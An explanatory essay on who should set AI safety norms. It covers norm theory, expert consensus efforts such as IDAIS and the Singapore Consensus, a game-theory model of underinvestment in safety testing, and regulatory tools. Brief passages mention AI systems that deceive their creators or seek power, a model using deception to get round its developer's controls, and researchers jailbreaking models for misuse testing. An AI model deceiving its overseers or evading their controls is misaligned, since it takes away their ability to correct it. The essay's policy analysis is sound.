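# Who should set AI safety norms: governments, researchers, companies or civil society

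## How a safety norm is made and who takes part

AI safety norms are shared expectations about what developers and users of powerful AI systems must or must not do to prevent harm. They cover how people build, test, release and then monitor a system. Most of the recent debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A norm can exist without a law, or it can be written into a statute and enforced with fines.

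People disagree about who should write these norms. Governments can bind everyone, the companies that build the models know them best, outside researchers have less commercial interest, and the public bears much of the risk. A common proposal is for experts to set the norms and governments to implement and enforce them, but others want governments to lead from the start. The dispute is hard to settle as a single question because "setting a norm" covers several jobs that require different skills and kinds of authority.

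### What counts as a norm

Political scientists largely agree that a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, the definition given in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998). The identity might be "state", "doctor" or "AI developer". A norm differs from a habit because people feel they ought to follow it. They disapprove when someone breaks it and praise those who follow it, though once a norm is well established, following it may draw no reaction.

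Researchers can detect a norm by looking for the excuses people make when they break it. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the United States, which kept using land mines in South Korea and kept explaining why it had to. Without an emerging norm against mines, American officials would have had no need to explain. By the same test, if an AI developer releases a model before publishing its safety results and then apologises for the delay, the apology shows that there is a norm of publishing them first.

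A technical standard is a detailed written specification of how to meet a norm, usually from a standards body. If the norm is to test before release whether a model helps with biological weapons, a technical standard would set the questions, the number of attempts and the testers' qualifications.

*Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010), a study of the codes that firms, campaigners and governments have written for global business, distinguishes coordination standards from regulatory ones. With a coordination standard, such as the size of a shipping container, each firm gains by doing what the others do, so the standard needs little enforcement once enough firms have joined. A regulatory standard asks a firm to give something up for the benefit of outsiders, so each firm does best if its rivals comply and it does not (game theorists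 call this a prisoner's dilemma). Safety testing is mostly of the second kind. A developer that spends two months on tests may lose two months to its competitors, and many of the people the tests protect are not its customers. Agreement on the text of a safety norm therefore does not ensure that developers will comply with it.

Soft law means principles, codes and pledges that guide conduct but are not directly enforced by courts. Hard law is binding, and courts or regulators can penalise those who break it. AI governance has plenty of both. In his essay *Governing AI With Intelligence* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), Urs Gasser counted hundreds of ethics principles alongside the work of standards bodies and hundreds of legislative bills, with the European Union's AI Act the most comprehensive law among them.

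The line between soft and hard norms is blurry. Abbott and Snidal note that large customers, trade associations and campaigners can make a voluntary code compulsory in practice. The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights, a code for companies that rely on security forces, were also incorporated into binding agreements between multinational investors and host governments. Conversely, private codes have taken their benchmarks from treaty rules that states never made effective.

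### The six stages

Making a norm work takes six pieces of work.

1. Finding the hazard: someone shows that a system can cause a particular harm, and roughly how.
2. Deciding how much risk is acceptable: someone weighs the benefits of a system against its dangers, which often fall on different people.
3. Writing the detailed rule: drafters turn the decision into instructions precise enough to follow or to break.
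4. Adopting it: a legislature passes the rule, a regulator issues it, or a company's board signs up to it.
5. Checking compliance: inspectors, auditors or outside testers find out whether people do what the rule requires.
6. Punishing breaches: somebody imposes a fine, withdraws a licence or a contract, or names the offender in public.

Abbott and Snidal's list of regulatory functions is similar to this one but starts at rule-making. The two earlier steps should be listed separately because one concerns facts and the other concerns values. Experiments can largely answer whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, but a virologist has no special standing to decide for everyone else whether society should accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of that help reaching the wrong person.

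Checking compliance and punishing violations depend on each other. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, reports that people who study regulation commonly think monitoring achieves little unless incentives or penalties back it up, even where an industry partly regulates itself. Schiff adds that such a regime is expensive, and that a badly designed one can slow innovation without providing the intended protection.

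The norm that developers should test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release has gone at least partly through every stage. Researchers and policymakers raised the hazard when they warned that AI might lower the barriers to biological weapons, among other dangers, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records. On acceptable risk, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends setting capability thresholds in advance wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, though developers have so far set many of these thresholds themselves. Company staff wrote early versions of the detailed rule in their published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. A European code of practice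 has since addressed similar matters. In July 2023, seven leading companies adopted the norm voluntarily when they agreed with the White House on safeguards that included security testing, and the European Union adopted it in binding form when it passed its AI Act the next year. AI safety institutes, which are government technical bodies that test advanced models but usually have no power to regulate them, do some of the checking. The AI Act provides for fines, while the 2023 safeguards carried no penalties.

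Less work is done on the later steps of that sequence, and the same is true of national preparations more widely. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. At most seven of the 24 (fewer than 30 per cent) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

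### How a norm spreads

The six stages describe how a single rule is made, but not why something a few people want becomes something everybody expects. Finnemore and Sikkink explain this shift with a life cycle of three phases, which they call emergence, cascade and internalisation.

A new norm needs people who care enough to push for it, known as norm entrepreneurs, and an organisation to push from. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and went on to help found what became the Red Cross, which campaigned for the protection of the wounded and those who treat them. The campaign had to displace an existing practice, since commanders were used to treating captured medical staff as spoils of war. The organisation also shapes the norm. Economists at the World Bank, for example, resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of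 the benefits. An AI company or a trade ministry will plausibly influence the safety norms developed inside it too.

In most cases a norm must then find its way into formal rules and organisations, which settle what counts as a violation and how others should respond. (Women's suffrage is an exception. It spread before any international body had written it down.)

The cascade begins at a tipping point, which Finnemore and Sikkink say rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Only twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, but some forty-eight others did so in the next twenty years. Support for the ban on land mines grew much faster, from 60 states in May 1997 to 124 that December. A cascade requires socialisation, in which governments and campaigners praise states that conform, censure those that do not, and sometimes add material rewards or sanctions.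 This pressure works because governments want approval abroad, partly because it helps their standing at home, and because their leaders want to belong and to think well of themselves.

A norm also needs the support of critical states, meaning those without which it fails in its purpose. Britain and France were critical to the land mine ban because they produced land mines. For frontier AI, the critical states are the handful where companies develop the most advanced systems. Even a widely adopted norm can lack the support of a critical state. All 193 UNESCO member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, far more than a third, but the United States, which rejoined UNESCO in 2023, had still not adopted it by March 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Wording may matter too, as several scholars reviewed by Finnemore and Sikkink argue that clear and specific norms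 do better than ambiguous ones.

A norm is internalised when people stop discussing it and simply follow it. This happens largely through professional training, as when medical schools teach doctors to value life above all else, and through repetition. Pre-release testing of AI is not yet internalised, as companies and governments still argue in public about how much of it to do and who should see the results.

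Many norms never reach a tipping point, and established norms can decay. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how safety standards at AI companies can erode over a series of releases in which nothing visibly goes wrong. It draws on the public accounts of researchers who left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders. The paper is conceptual and leaves to later work a systematic comparison of successive company policies, which would show how fast standards erode and whether the erosion is general.

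Applying the life cycle to AI at all is also problematic, because Finnemore and Sikkink built it to explain how states behave, whereas AI safety norms mostly concern how companies behave. Such a norm may have to spread among both governments and developers, and it may spread faster in one group than in the other.

### Who takes part, and what they bring

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, identifies the parties that could shape advanced AI, from laboratories and chip suppliers to states, standards bodies and the media, and treats each as having its own means of influence. These parties can be compared on the four things that Abbott and Snidal say effective regulation requires: expertise, operational capacity (which includes money and management), independence from the firms being regulated, and representativeness. No single kind of actor has all four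 when regulation crosses borders.

Governments bring law, money and the power to coerce. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that companies and civil society now take part in much AI diplomacy, but states retain the decisive say in setting the agenda, negotiating, and implementing soft-law commitments. Governments often lack inside knowledge of business practice, and each tends to put its national interest first.

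Companies can bring access to the models but not independence. They know a system's training data, design and quirks before anyone else does, and Schiff observes that they can also pay for some of the strongest expertise.

Universities and other outside researchers can supply knowledge independent of the companies selling AI, but they need enough access from those companies to be useful. Social scientists add evidence about how groups come to accept rules and why staff ignore them. *Agentic AI* (2025) argues for drawing on sociology, social psychology and behavioural economics, partly because AI systems that interact quickly and at large scale could establish harmful norms that are hard to correct.

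Civil society, which includes charities, unions, campaigners and consumer bodies, brings in the interests of the people a rule affects. These groups are independent of industry and can mobilise public opinion, but they are usually short of money and technical staff. Opponents also often ask whom they represent. The question is fair because, as Abbott and Snidal note, a group may choose policies that please its donors or its loudest activists.

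At standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, the European committee CEN and the engineers' association IEEE, committees write successive drafts, take comments and produce a text that an auditor can use. Abbott and Snidal warn that when firms write technical standards separately, they can end up with many incompatible ones.

### Capture and legitimacy

A recurring worry in arguments about who should decide is regulatory capture, the bending of rules or regulators toward the interests of those they regulate. J. Nicholas Ziegler, who organised the panel *The Dynamics of Multi-Level Regulatory Negotiation Across Policy Domains* (2016) at SASE's conference on economics and society, names George Stigler, Mancur Olson and James Q. Wilson as the main theorists of the idea. Capture usually happens because a favourable rule can be worth a fortune to one large firm,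 which will hire lobbyists to get it, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it.

Captured rules can still be strong. Abbott and Snidal note that wealthy British industrialists supported early laws against child labour because the laws limited competition from smaller firms that depended on cheap workers. A testing rule that only the richest AI developers could afford to meet might benefit them in the same way and still make the public safer. Ziegler also notes that a growing number of studies cast doubt on how much capture explains, so a company's involvement in making a rule is a reason to examine the rule closely but doesn't prove that it is bad.

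The other worry is legitimacy, the acceptance of a rule-maker's right to decide. People may grant it because those affected had a say or because the results are good, and a rule can meet one of these conditions without the other. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that legitimacy promotes compliance, and that ruling by force alone is almost impossible. Many people hope to gain legitimacy by giving the public some control over AI, but Schiff records the fear of "participation-washing", in which an organisation consults people for show and ignores what they tell it. Businesses and campaigners also judge legitimacy by such different criteria that a rule-maker who wins over one side may lose authority with the other.

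### What it means to lead

"Lead", "implement" and "enforce" refer to different stages of work. Leading can mean identifying the hazard, deciding how much risk is acceptable or drafting the text. Implementing usually covers adopting a rule and applying it day to day, and enforcing covers checking compliance and imposing penalties. An actor can lead in some of these tasks and follow in others.

Older cases show that the groups involved in making norms readily switch roles. When banks drafted the Equator Principles, a 2003 code on the social and environmental effects of the projects they finance, they followed rules that the World Bank's private lending arm had already written, and took its advice. The United Nations Environment Programme helped found the Global Reporting Initiative, which sets standards for companies' social and environmental reports, then stepped back while firms and campaigners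 ran it. In AI, developers led in writing the tests for dangerous capabilities. European legislators led in making safety duties binding, and the same developers must now comply with them.

The World Internet Conference proposes dividing duties according to who controls a system, who has the information and who can respond. Staff of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent were among the contributors. The principle suits testing, monitoring and repair, where the party closest to the model can act soonest. It is much less well suited to deciding what risk is acceptable, because control over a model gives a company no right to choose how much danger other people should live with. Expertise raises the same difficulty. Someone who wants scientists to lead and governments to implement may mean only that scientists should identify the dangers, which few would dispute. Or they may be making the far larger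 claim that scientists should also decide which dangers the public must accept.

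## The case for experts setting the norms and governments carrying them out

Supporters of this view think that the people who understand how AI systems fail should define safe practice. Governments would then adopt the definition, pay for the research behind it and punish developers who ignore it. They argue that an official who wants developers to test whether a model deceives its users needs someone to explain what deception looks like in a model and how to provoke it, and that the people who can do this are mostly researchers. Supporters also cite the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on safety rules for gene-splicing experiments before any law required them.

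The case for experts is also diplomatic. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that state-led talks cannot escape politics, while scientists can admit uncertainty more easily because they are under less pressure to sound sure. Scientists from rival countries can therefore sometimes agree on the facts of a hazard even when their governments are on poor terms.

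Governments would still have plenty to do if experts set the norms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) observes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. On AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, it describes the science as fairly mature and identifies the main gaps as common standards, adoption and safeguards that users cannot remove. If developers have a safeguard but don't use it, somebody has to make them use it, and another research paper will not help much.

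### How expert advice becomes policy

The main theory of how experts come to influence governments comes from political science. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special journal issue, Haas (1992) describes an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging whether a claim is true, and practical problems they want policy to solve. They need not be natural scientists. A school of economists such as the Keynesians can qualify, but economists as a whole are only a profession because they share no policy goal.

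Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from the interest groups they may resemble by how they respond to contrary evidence. Experts would withdraw from the policy debate if their causal beliefs proved wrong, whereas an interest group would carry on. For example, a researcher and a company lobbyist might both support licences for powerful AI models, but on this account only the researcher would drop the idea if tests showed that the models were harmless.

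The process begins with uncertainty. Officials facing a new technical problem may not know what will happen, or even which outcome would be best for their country, although many theories of international politics assume that states know their own interests. Officials often don't realize how little they understand until a crisis or a striking scientific finding leads them to seek advice.

The experts then explain the problem's causes, work out who would gain and lose from each response, and rule out options that will not work. This gives them power even though officials make the final choice. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

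Finally, experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, and officials who have accepted the experts' framing spread it to other governments. Once institutions have adopted that framing, cooperation can continue after the conditions that produced it have ended.

Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, reviews cases that fit this pattern. Governments did not discuss services as a form of trade until specialists persuaded them to include services in world trade negotiations. The specialists' influence waned once governments were convinced. A group of arms control experts, all American, helped bring about the international regime under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A study of acid rain policy in the European Union found that experts were more likely to have influence in the early stages of policymaking, roughly where much AI policy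 still is.

Haas acknowledges that his theory has limits. Earlier studies found that scientists had only slight and short-lived effects on American policy, and he expects the distribution of power among states to constrain any group of experts. Officials may also consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, to delay one, or to have someone to blame. More basically, Haas studies whether experts have influence and leaves aside whether their advice is correct. His theory can explain how AI researchers might come to set safety norms, but it gives no reason to think they should.

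### What researchers have agreed across borders

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) look like an attempt to build an epistemic community for AI. Four computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first one near Oxford in October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, published by IDAIS, sets out the joint statements from four meetings, which make more specific demands over time.

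| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance, and policies to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on developing systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
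| Venice, September 2024 | International agreements and institutions for emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and more money for safety research, including ways to verify safety claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory testing and monitoring of advanced models, global red lines with an international body to coordinate verification, and research into systems that are safe by design |

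The Venice text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* divides the work much as this view recommends. Experts and safety authorities would update a list of verified practices as the science changed. Developers would have to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing, and countries could make market access depend on compliance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also urges states to encourage AI safety institutes and independent audits.

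The Singapore Consensus is a milder document from a broader group. Singapore hosted the first meeting in April 2025, and according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, over 100 experts from 11 countries were behind the text that followed. The 2026 edition had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including officials from several governments and staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei. It describes itself as a scientific consensus on research priorities and "not a policy document", but Casper and Mindermann hope it will guide research funding and support new policy frameworks. They think national leaders should agree to share safety information and collaborate on research, and they compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on aviation safety. They also want agreed risk thresholds, secure facilities where outsiders can examine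 models, and shared reporting of incidents.

The broader group may have agreed partly because it asked for less. The two projects also don't fit together well on red lines. In 2024 the Beijing signatories wanted governments to prohibit certain systems, but in 2026 Casper and Mindermann still list defining clear, usable red lines for loss of control as a research priority. A government that wanted to enact the Beijing ban would have had to decide for itself what counts as a system that can seek power.

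Some signs suggest that the experts' language has reached governments. The Beijing and Shanghai participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, and in 2026 Xi Jinping spoke publicly about the risk of losing control of AI. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, this was his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. It is unclear whether he meant the same thing by loss of control as safety researchers do. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggested a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. The sequence of events also does not show that the Dialogues caused the remark.

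### From evidence to consensus

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, separates three jobs: producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. Researchers already produce many papers (NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025), and the International AI Safety Report synthesises the evidence. But when Bommasani wrote, before the United Nations formed its own scientific panel on AI, he could find no established process for forming a consensus. He thinks that joint statements by small groups are no substitute for a proper process.

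Bommasani argues that a consensus carries weight only if experts can easily take part and the result is based on evidence and free of outside pressure. NeurIPS 2024 drew over 16,000 people in person from many disciplines. The priorities of government summits change with the governments' politics. In 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of addressing the full range of AI risks, and in 2025 her successor, J. D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Bommasani therefore suggests some trials at NeurIPS that would take few resources. A standing group could work on points of disagreement throughout the year, a special track could publish papers that try to resolve them, and the conference could hold debates with surveys before and after to see how far researchers agree.

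He has two topics in mind where policy already depends on expert agreement. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art tools, but researchers have not agreed which evaluations qualify. The Biden administration required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, while others think computing power is a poor guide to danger. Computing power is at least easy to measure. Data on how people use a model after release may track risk better but are hard to collect. The case for expert leadership is strong on these topics because legislators have already decided to regulate and need technical answers.

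Many researchers would object that their field is too divided for this. Some expect AI to displace all human labour by 2027, while others think it is an important but normal technology. Bommasani replies that people who disagree about the future can still agree on better measurements and ways to reduce their uncertainty. He also concedes that climate scientists' search for consensus may have led them to downplay extreme possibilities. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus process could be least useful for the catastrophic dangers that the Dialogues were set up to address.

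Advocates of evidence-based AI policy add that governments should not just wait for scientists to agree. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to delay regulation, and AI companies could do the same. Governments can get evidence sooner by requiring developers to publish their safety practices and by tracking harms after release. They can also adopt if-then rules, which set out in advance how they will respond to a particular finding. People who disagree about whether a model will ever help a novice build a weapon can still agree on what should happen if one does.

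### What universities and social scientists can do

Academics test models independently of the companies that sell them. They also run many of the conferences and journals where researchers publish, and these can impose rules. NeurIPS has a reproducibility checklist and an ethics review, and because researchers need publications, it can change how they work even where no law requires it. But a company can release a model without submitting a paper. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that academics have become more open with their code and data, and that the most worrying secrecy is increasingly at companies with the most capable systems.

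Independent testers also face legal obstacles. To measure how easily a criminal could misuse a model, a researcher often has to jailbreak it (get round its safeguards). That usually breaks the developer's terms of service, and the researcher risks a ban or a lawsuit. Universities cannot grant themselves legal protection for good-faith testing. In May 2024, 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for such a protection, called a safe harbour, similar to the one some cybersecurity researchers already have.

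Technical researchers may also lack some of the skills that safety work needs. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that developers who want to train AI to do what people want must study how people answer questions about what they want, because the answers contain biases and can change with how the question is asked. They proposed experiments in which people play the role of AI systems. For example, two people might argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Researchers could then learn, before anyone relied on AI systems to debate, whether judges tend to pick the true answer.

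Several current AI safety methods involve studying people at least as much as software. Casper and Mindermann recommend uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves a would-be attacker's abilities, and real-world trials of how chatbots affect users' mental health, with a gradual release as in drug trials. Sociology has contributed the idea of the normalisation of deviance, which Diane Vaughan developed in her work on the Challenger space shuttle disaster and which critics now apply to AI companies.

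### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The most common objection is that how much risk to accept is a value judgement. Suppose all the relevant scientists agree that releasing a certain model would save 1,000 lives a year through better medicine, but would also carry a one in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone start an epidemic that kills ten million people. The expected deaths from an epidemic are also 1,000 a year, equal to the number of lives saved. Whether to release the model then depends on whether a single catastrophe is worse than the same number of separate deaths, and on who would face each danger, so more virology would not settle the decision.

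Haas accepts much of this. He writes that even decisions that look technical are usually about who gets what in society and what is given up for it, and that the presence of scientists can make these decisions seem more neutral than they are. His own definition of an epistemic community adds to the difficulty, because if its members share values as well as knowledge, officials who consult them get both.

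Those values may differ from other people's. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a consultation that drew over 1,500 written submissions before one of the summer 2026 meetings. Most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked capacity-building first. Even those who rank safety first may mean different things by it. Chatham House points out that China defines AI risks more explicitly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that developers could call a system safe when it works as its designers intended and is secure against hackers, even if it rejects a job applicant for reasons linked to race or gender. Without an explanation of the decision, the applicant may never be able to prove the harm.

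Defenders of expert leadership can reply by leaving the choice of acceptable risk to elected governments. Bommasani does roughly this when he asks NeurIPS to judge which evaluations are trustworthy, but not whether AI regulation is a good idea. This division is sensible and answers most of the objection, but defenders who adopt it give up much of their original claim.

In practice, it is also hard to separate scientific questions from value judgments. Navaie proposes that researchers treat any chance of catastrophic failure as unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. This rule appears in a code of research standards, but it is partly a decision about how cautious society should be. Someone who cared more about the benefits of an early release could accept all of the science and still reject the rule.

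### A small field that depends on companies

Another objection is that the experts may belong to the same community. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describe one that grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) and the study of threats to human survival. Its members are connected through web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions, and they work in companies, universities and policy organisations. An official might hear the same opinion from all three and mistake it for independent agreement.

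Some of the same people are behind several of the international statements, which gives this worry some support. Bengio, Yao, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield signed all four of the Dialogues' statements. Eight of the 14 people on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus had signed at least one of those four. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. These documents are therefore weaker evidence of independent agreement than their number suggests. Still, the signatories include Chinese deans, a former president of Ireland and the chair of a European standards committee, so a single social circle can hardly explain all of the agreement.

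Cross hypothesizes that the more cohesive an epistemic community is, the more it influences policy. If she is right, the cohesion that makes critics doubt the field's judgement also helps the field influence policy.

Officials can also choose which experts to hear. Deepak P. argues that governments and corporations drove the surge of interest in AI safety in late 2023, with little involvement from academics. By then, scholars had spent years studying fairness, accountability and transparency in AI and had founded several conferences on these topics. Chatham House similarly warns that policymakers can co-opt or reframe supposedly independent expertise, or blame the experts when things go wrong.

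Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from AI companies, whose employees also attend in large numbers and sit in its leadership. He thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic, because a conference can't step aside from its main sponsors the way a reviewer can step aside when they have worked with an author. Still, researchers with company ties do not always take the company's side. By signing the Shanghai statement, Sam Bowman of Anthropic asked governments to impose mandatory testing on firms like his employer, although large developers may mind such rules less than small ones do.

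The most detailed answer to these doubts is Navaie's proposal, published in July 2026, that the field adopt explicit rules of evidence. Most AI research shows what a system can do, but a safety claim has to show what it will not do, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave. A good average score is weak evidence against a rare disaster. Under Navaie's eight principles, researchers would register their hypotheses in advance, release their code and data, report failures, and disclose their funding and any special access to models. They would commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim, in which an independent team tries to break the result. A graded disclosure scheme would let them withhold dangerous or confidential details if they explained what they had left out and why.

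Navaie checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations seriously, so the researchers seem candid about their doubts but rarely have outsiders check their results. Navaie classified the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent.

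Hostile replication would be a good remedy for groupthink if the replicators came from outside the usual circle. Disclosure would reveal the dependence on companies but not reduce it. Navaie also recognises that whoever adopts the code first takes on burdens that others avoid, and so relies on publishers, funders and laboratories to apply it. A funder can make the code a condition of a grant, but a company that pays for its own research and publishes little of it would probably follow the code only if a government required it to.

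## The case for governments taking the lead

A company that ignores a code of research standards loses very little, whereas one that ignores a statute can end up in court. The case for putting governments in charge starts from that difference. On this view, legislators and regulators should decide what developers must do and how much danger the public should accept, with scientists advising them. Wheeler (2026), in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, describes the aim as getting AI laboratories to make decisions in the public interest. (Tom Wheeler ran the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, under President Obama.)

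The main arguments for governments taking the lead are that only they can bind every developer, that only they answer to voters, and that competing companies will supply too little safety because it also benefits people who don't pay for it.

### Binding every developer and answering to voters

A voluntary promise covers only the companies that make it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wants the rules to be compulsory, as they are for aircraft and medicines. He argues that one company's refusal to comply could endanger the public.

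But a statute binds only the companies that a state's courts can reach. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* that single countries struggle to constrain a technology whose models and data cross borders, and they want a framework centred on the United Nations. Governments could create one because they can make treaties, which companies can't. Until they do, no government binds every developer, so governments have the power described in the first argument only when they act together.

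Scientific training doesn't entitle anyone to choose how much danger other people live with, which was a problem for the case for experts. Voters can at least remove a legislator who chooses badly. They also seem to care about the subject. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 US midterms, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But voters can use an election to press Congress to act on AI, not to decide which models need testing or for how long. And people in Lagos or Jakarta, who would share the consequences of an American company's mistake, can't vote in US elections.

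### Why competing developers spend too little on safety

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from benefiting from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Preventing an AI-assisted epidemic is an example. A developer whose tests prevent one protects its rivals' customers as well as its own, and can't charge any of them for that protection.

A simple game shows what competition does to such a good. Two developers, A and B, must each decide whether to test a new model thoroughly. The figures are invented, in millions of dollars:

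- Each developer starts with an expected profit of 100.
- Testing costs 20.
- If only one developer tests, it releases later and loses 30 in sales to the other.
- Each developer that skips testing makes an accident more likely, which costs both developers 30 on average in lost business.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 80, B gets 80 | A gets 20, B gets 100 |
| **A skips** | A gets 100, B gets 20 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

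If B tests, A gets 80 by testing and 100 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 20 by testing and 40 by skipping. So whatever B does, A gains 20 by skipping, and the same is true for B. Both skip and get 40 each, half what they would get if both tested.

A fine of more than 20 for skipping would lead both developers to test instead, if inspectors catch every offender. With a fine of 25, A would get 75 by skipping when B tests (against 80 for testing) and 15 by skipping when B skips (against 20). Since both test, nobody pays the fine. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 80, because its deterrent effect depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. In general, the fine must be larger than g/p, where g is the gain from skipping and p is the probability of detection.

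So far, the developers could in principle solve the problem with an enforceable pact, since both would prefer 80 to 40. They lose that motive if accidents mostly hurt other people. Suppose each skipped test reduces each developer's payoff by only 5 instead of 30, and the rest of the harm falls on the public. Both developers now get 90 if they both skip testing and still get 80 if they both test, so neither wants a pact. This version makes a stronger case for government than the usual one, because cooperation within the industry would not fix the problem. The fine needed to deter skipping also rises, to 45.

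People in the industry describe their position much as the first version does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view among American developers that progress may soon require a slowdown, but that no lab can risk slowing down alone. Some insiders are more pessimistic and told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

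Amodei has long hoped that reputation would change the payoffs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. In the game, if testing added more than 20 to a developer's payoff through extra talent and customers, both developers would test without any law. Amodei calls the effect of reputation very strong, but he also says the commercial race to the bottom is very real, and he now wants legislation.

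Contrary to the simple model, investors don't always seem to punish caution. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the company announced it would delay training its next model. One morning's trading is weak evidence, however, and investors may have been reacting more to the proposed law than to the delay.

### What a regulator would have to know

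Governments can lead with light tools or heavy ones, and the heavier tools generally require the regulator to know more.

Disclosure duties are the lightest option. California and New York already require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on that approach. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding regular reports on a developer's overall risk and a published review by an independent evaluator. A regulator can enforce such rules without knowing whether a model is safe, but it must know whom they cover and which events developers must report, so small differences in wording matter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a federal draft from June 2026. Unlike the state laws, the draft would have counted some incidents as critical even if nobody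 was harmed, but it left out cases in which a model uses deception to get round its developer's controls.

A company can also comply only on paper. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate policy. He can't see how to write requirements for a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game.

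Licensing makes permission to operate depend on the company's conduct. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal modelled on the oversight of national banks. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, smaller ones would need one from a new authority, and all would have to renew every ten years. Executives would certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury. The regulator would have to judge a company's management and internal controls, as bank supervisors have long done. It would also need a definition of an AI company, which Jayapal's framework doesn't provide.

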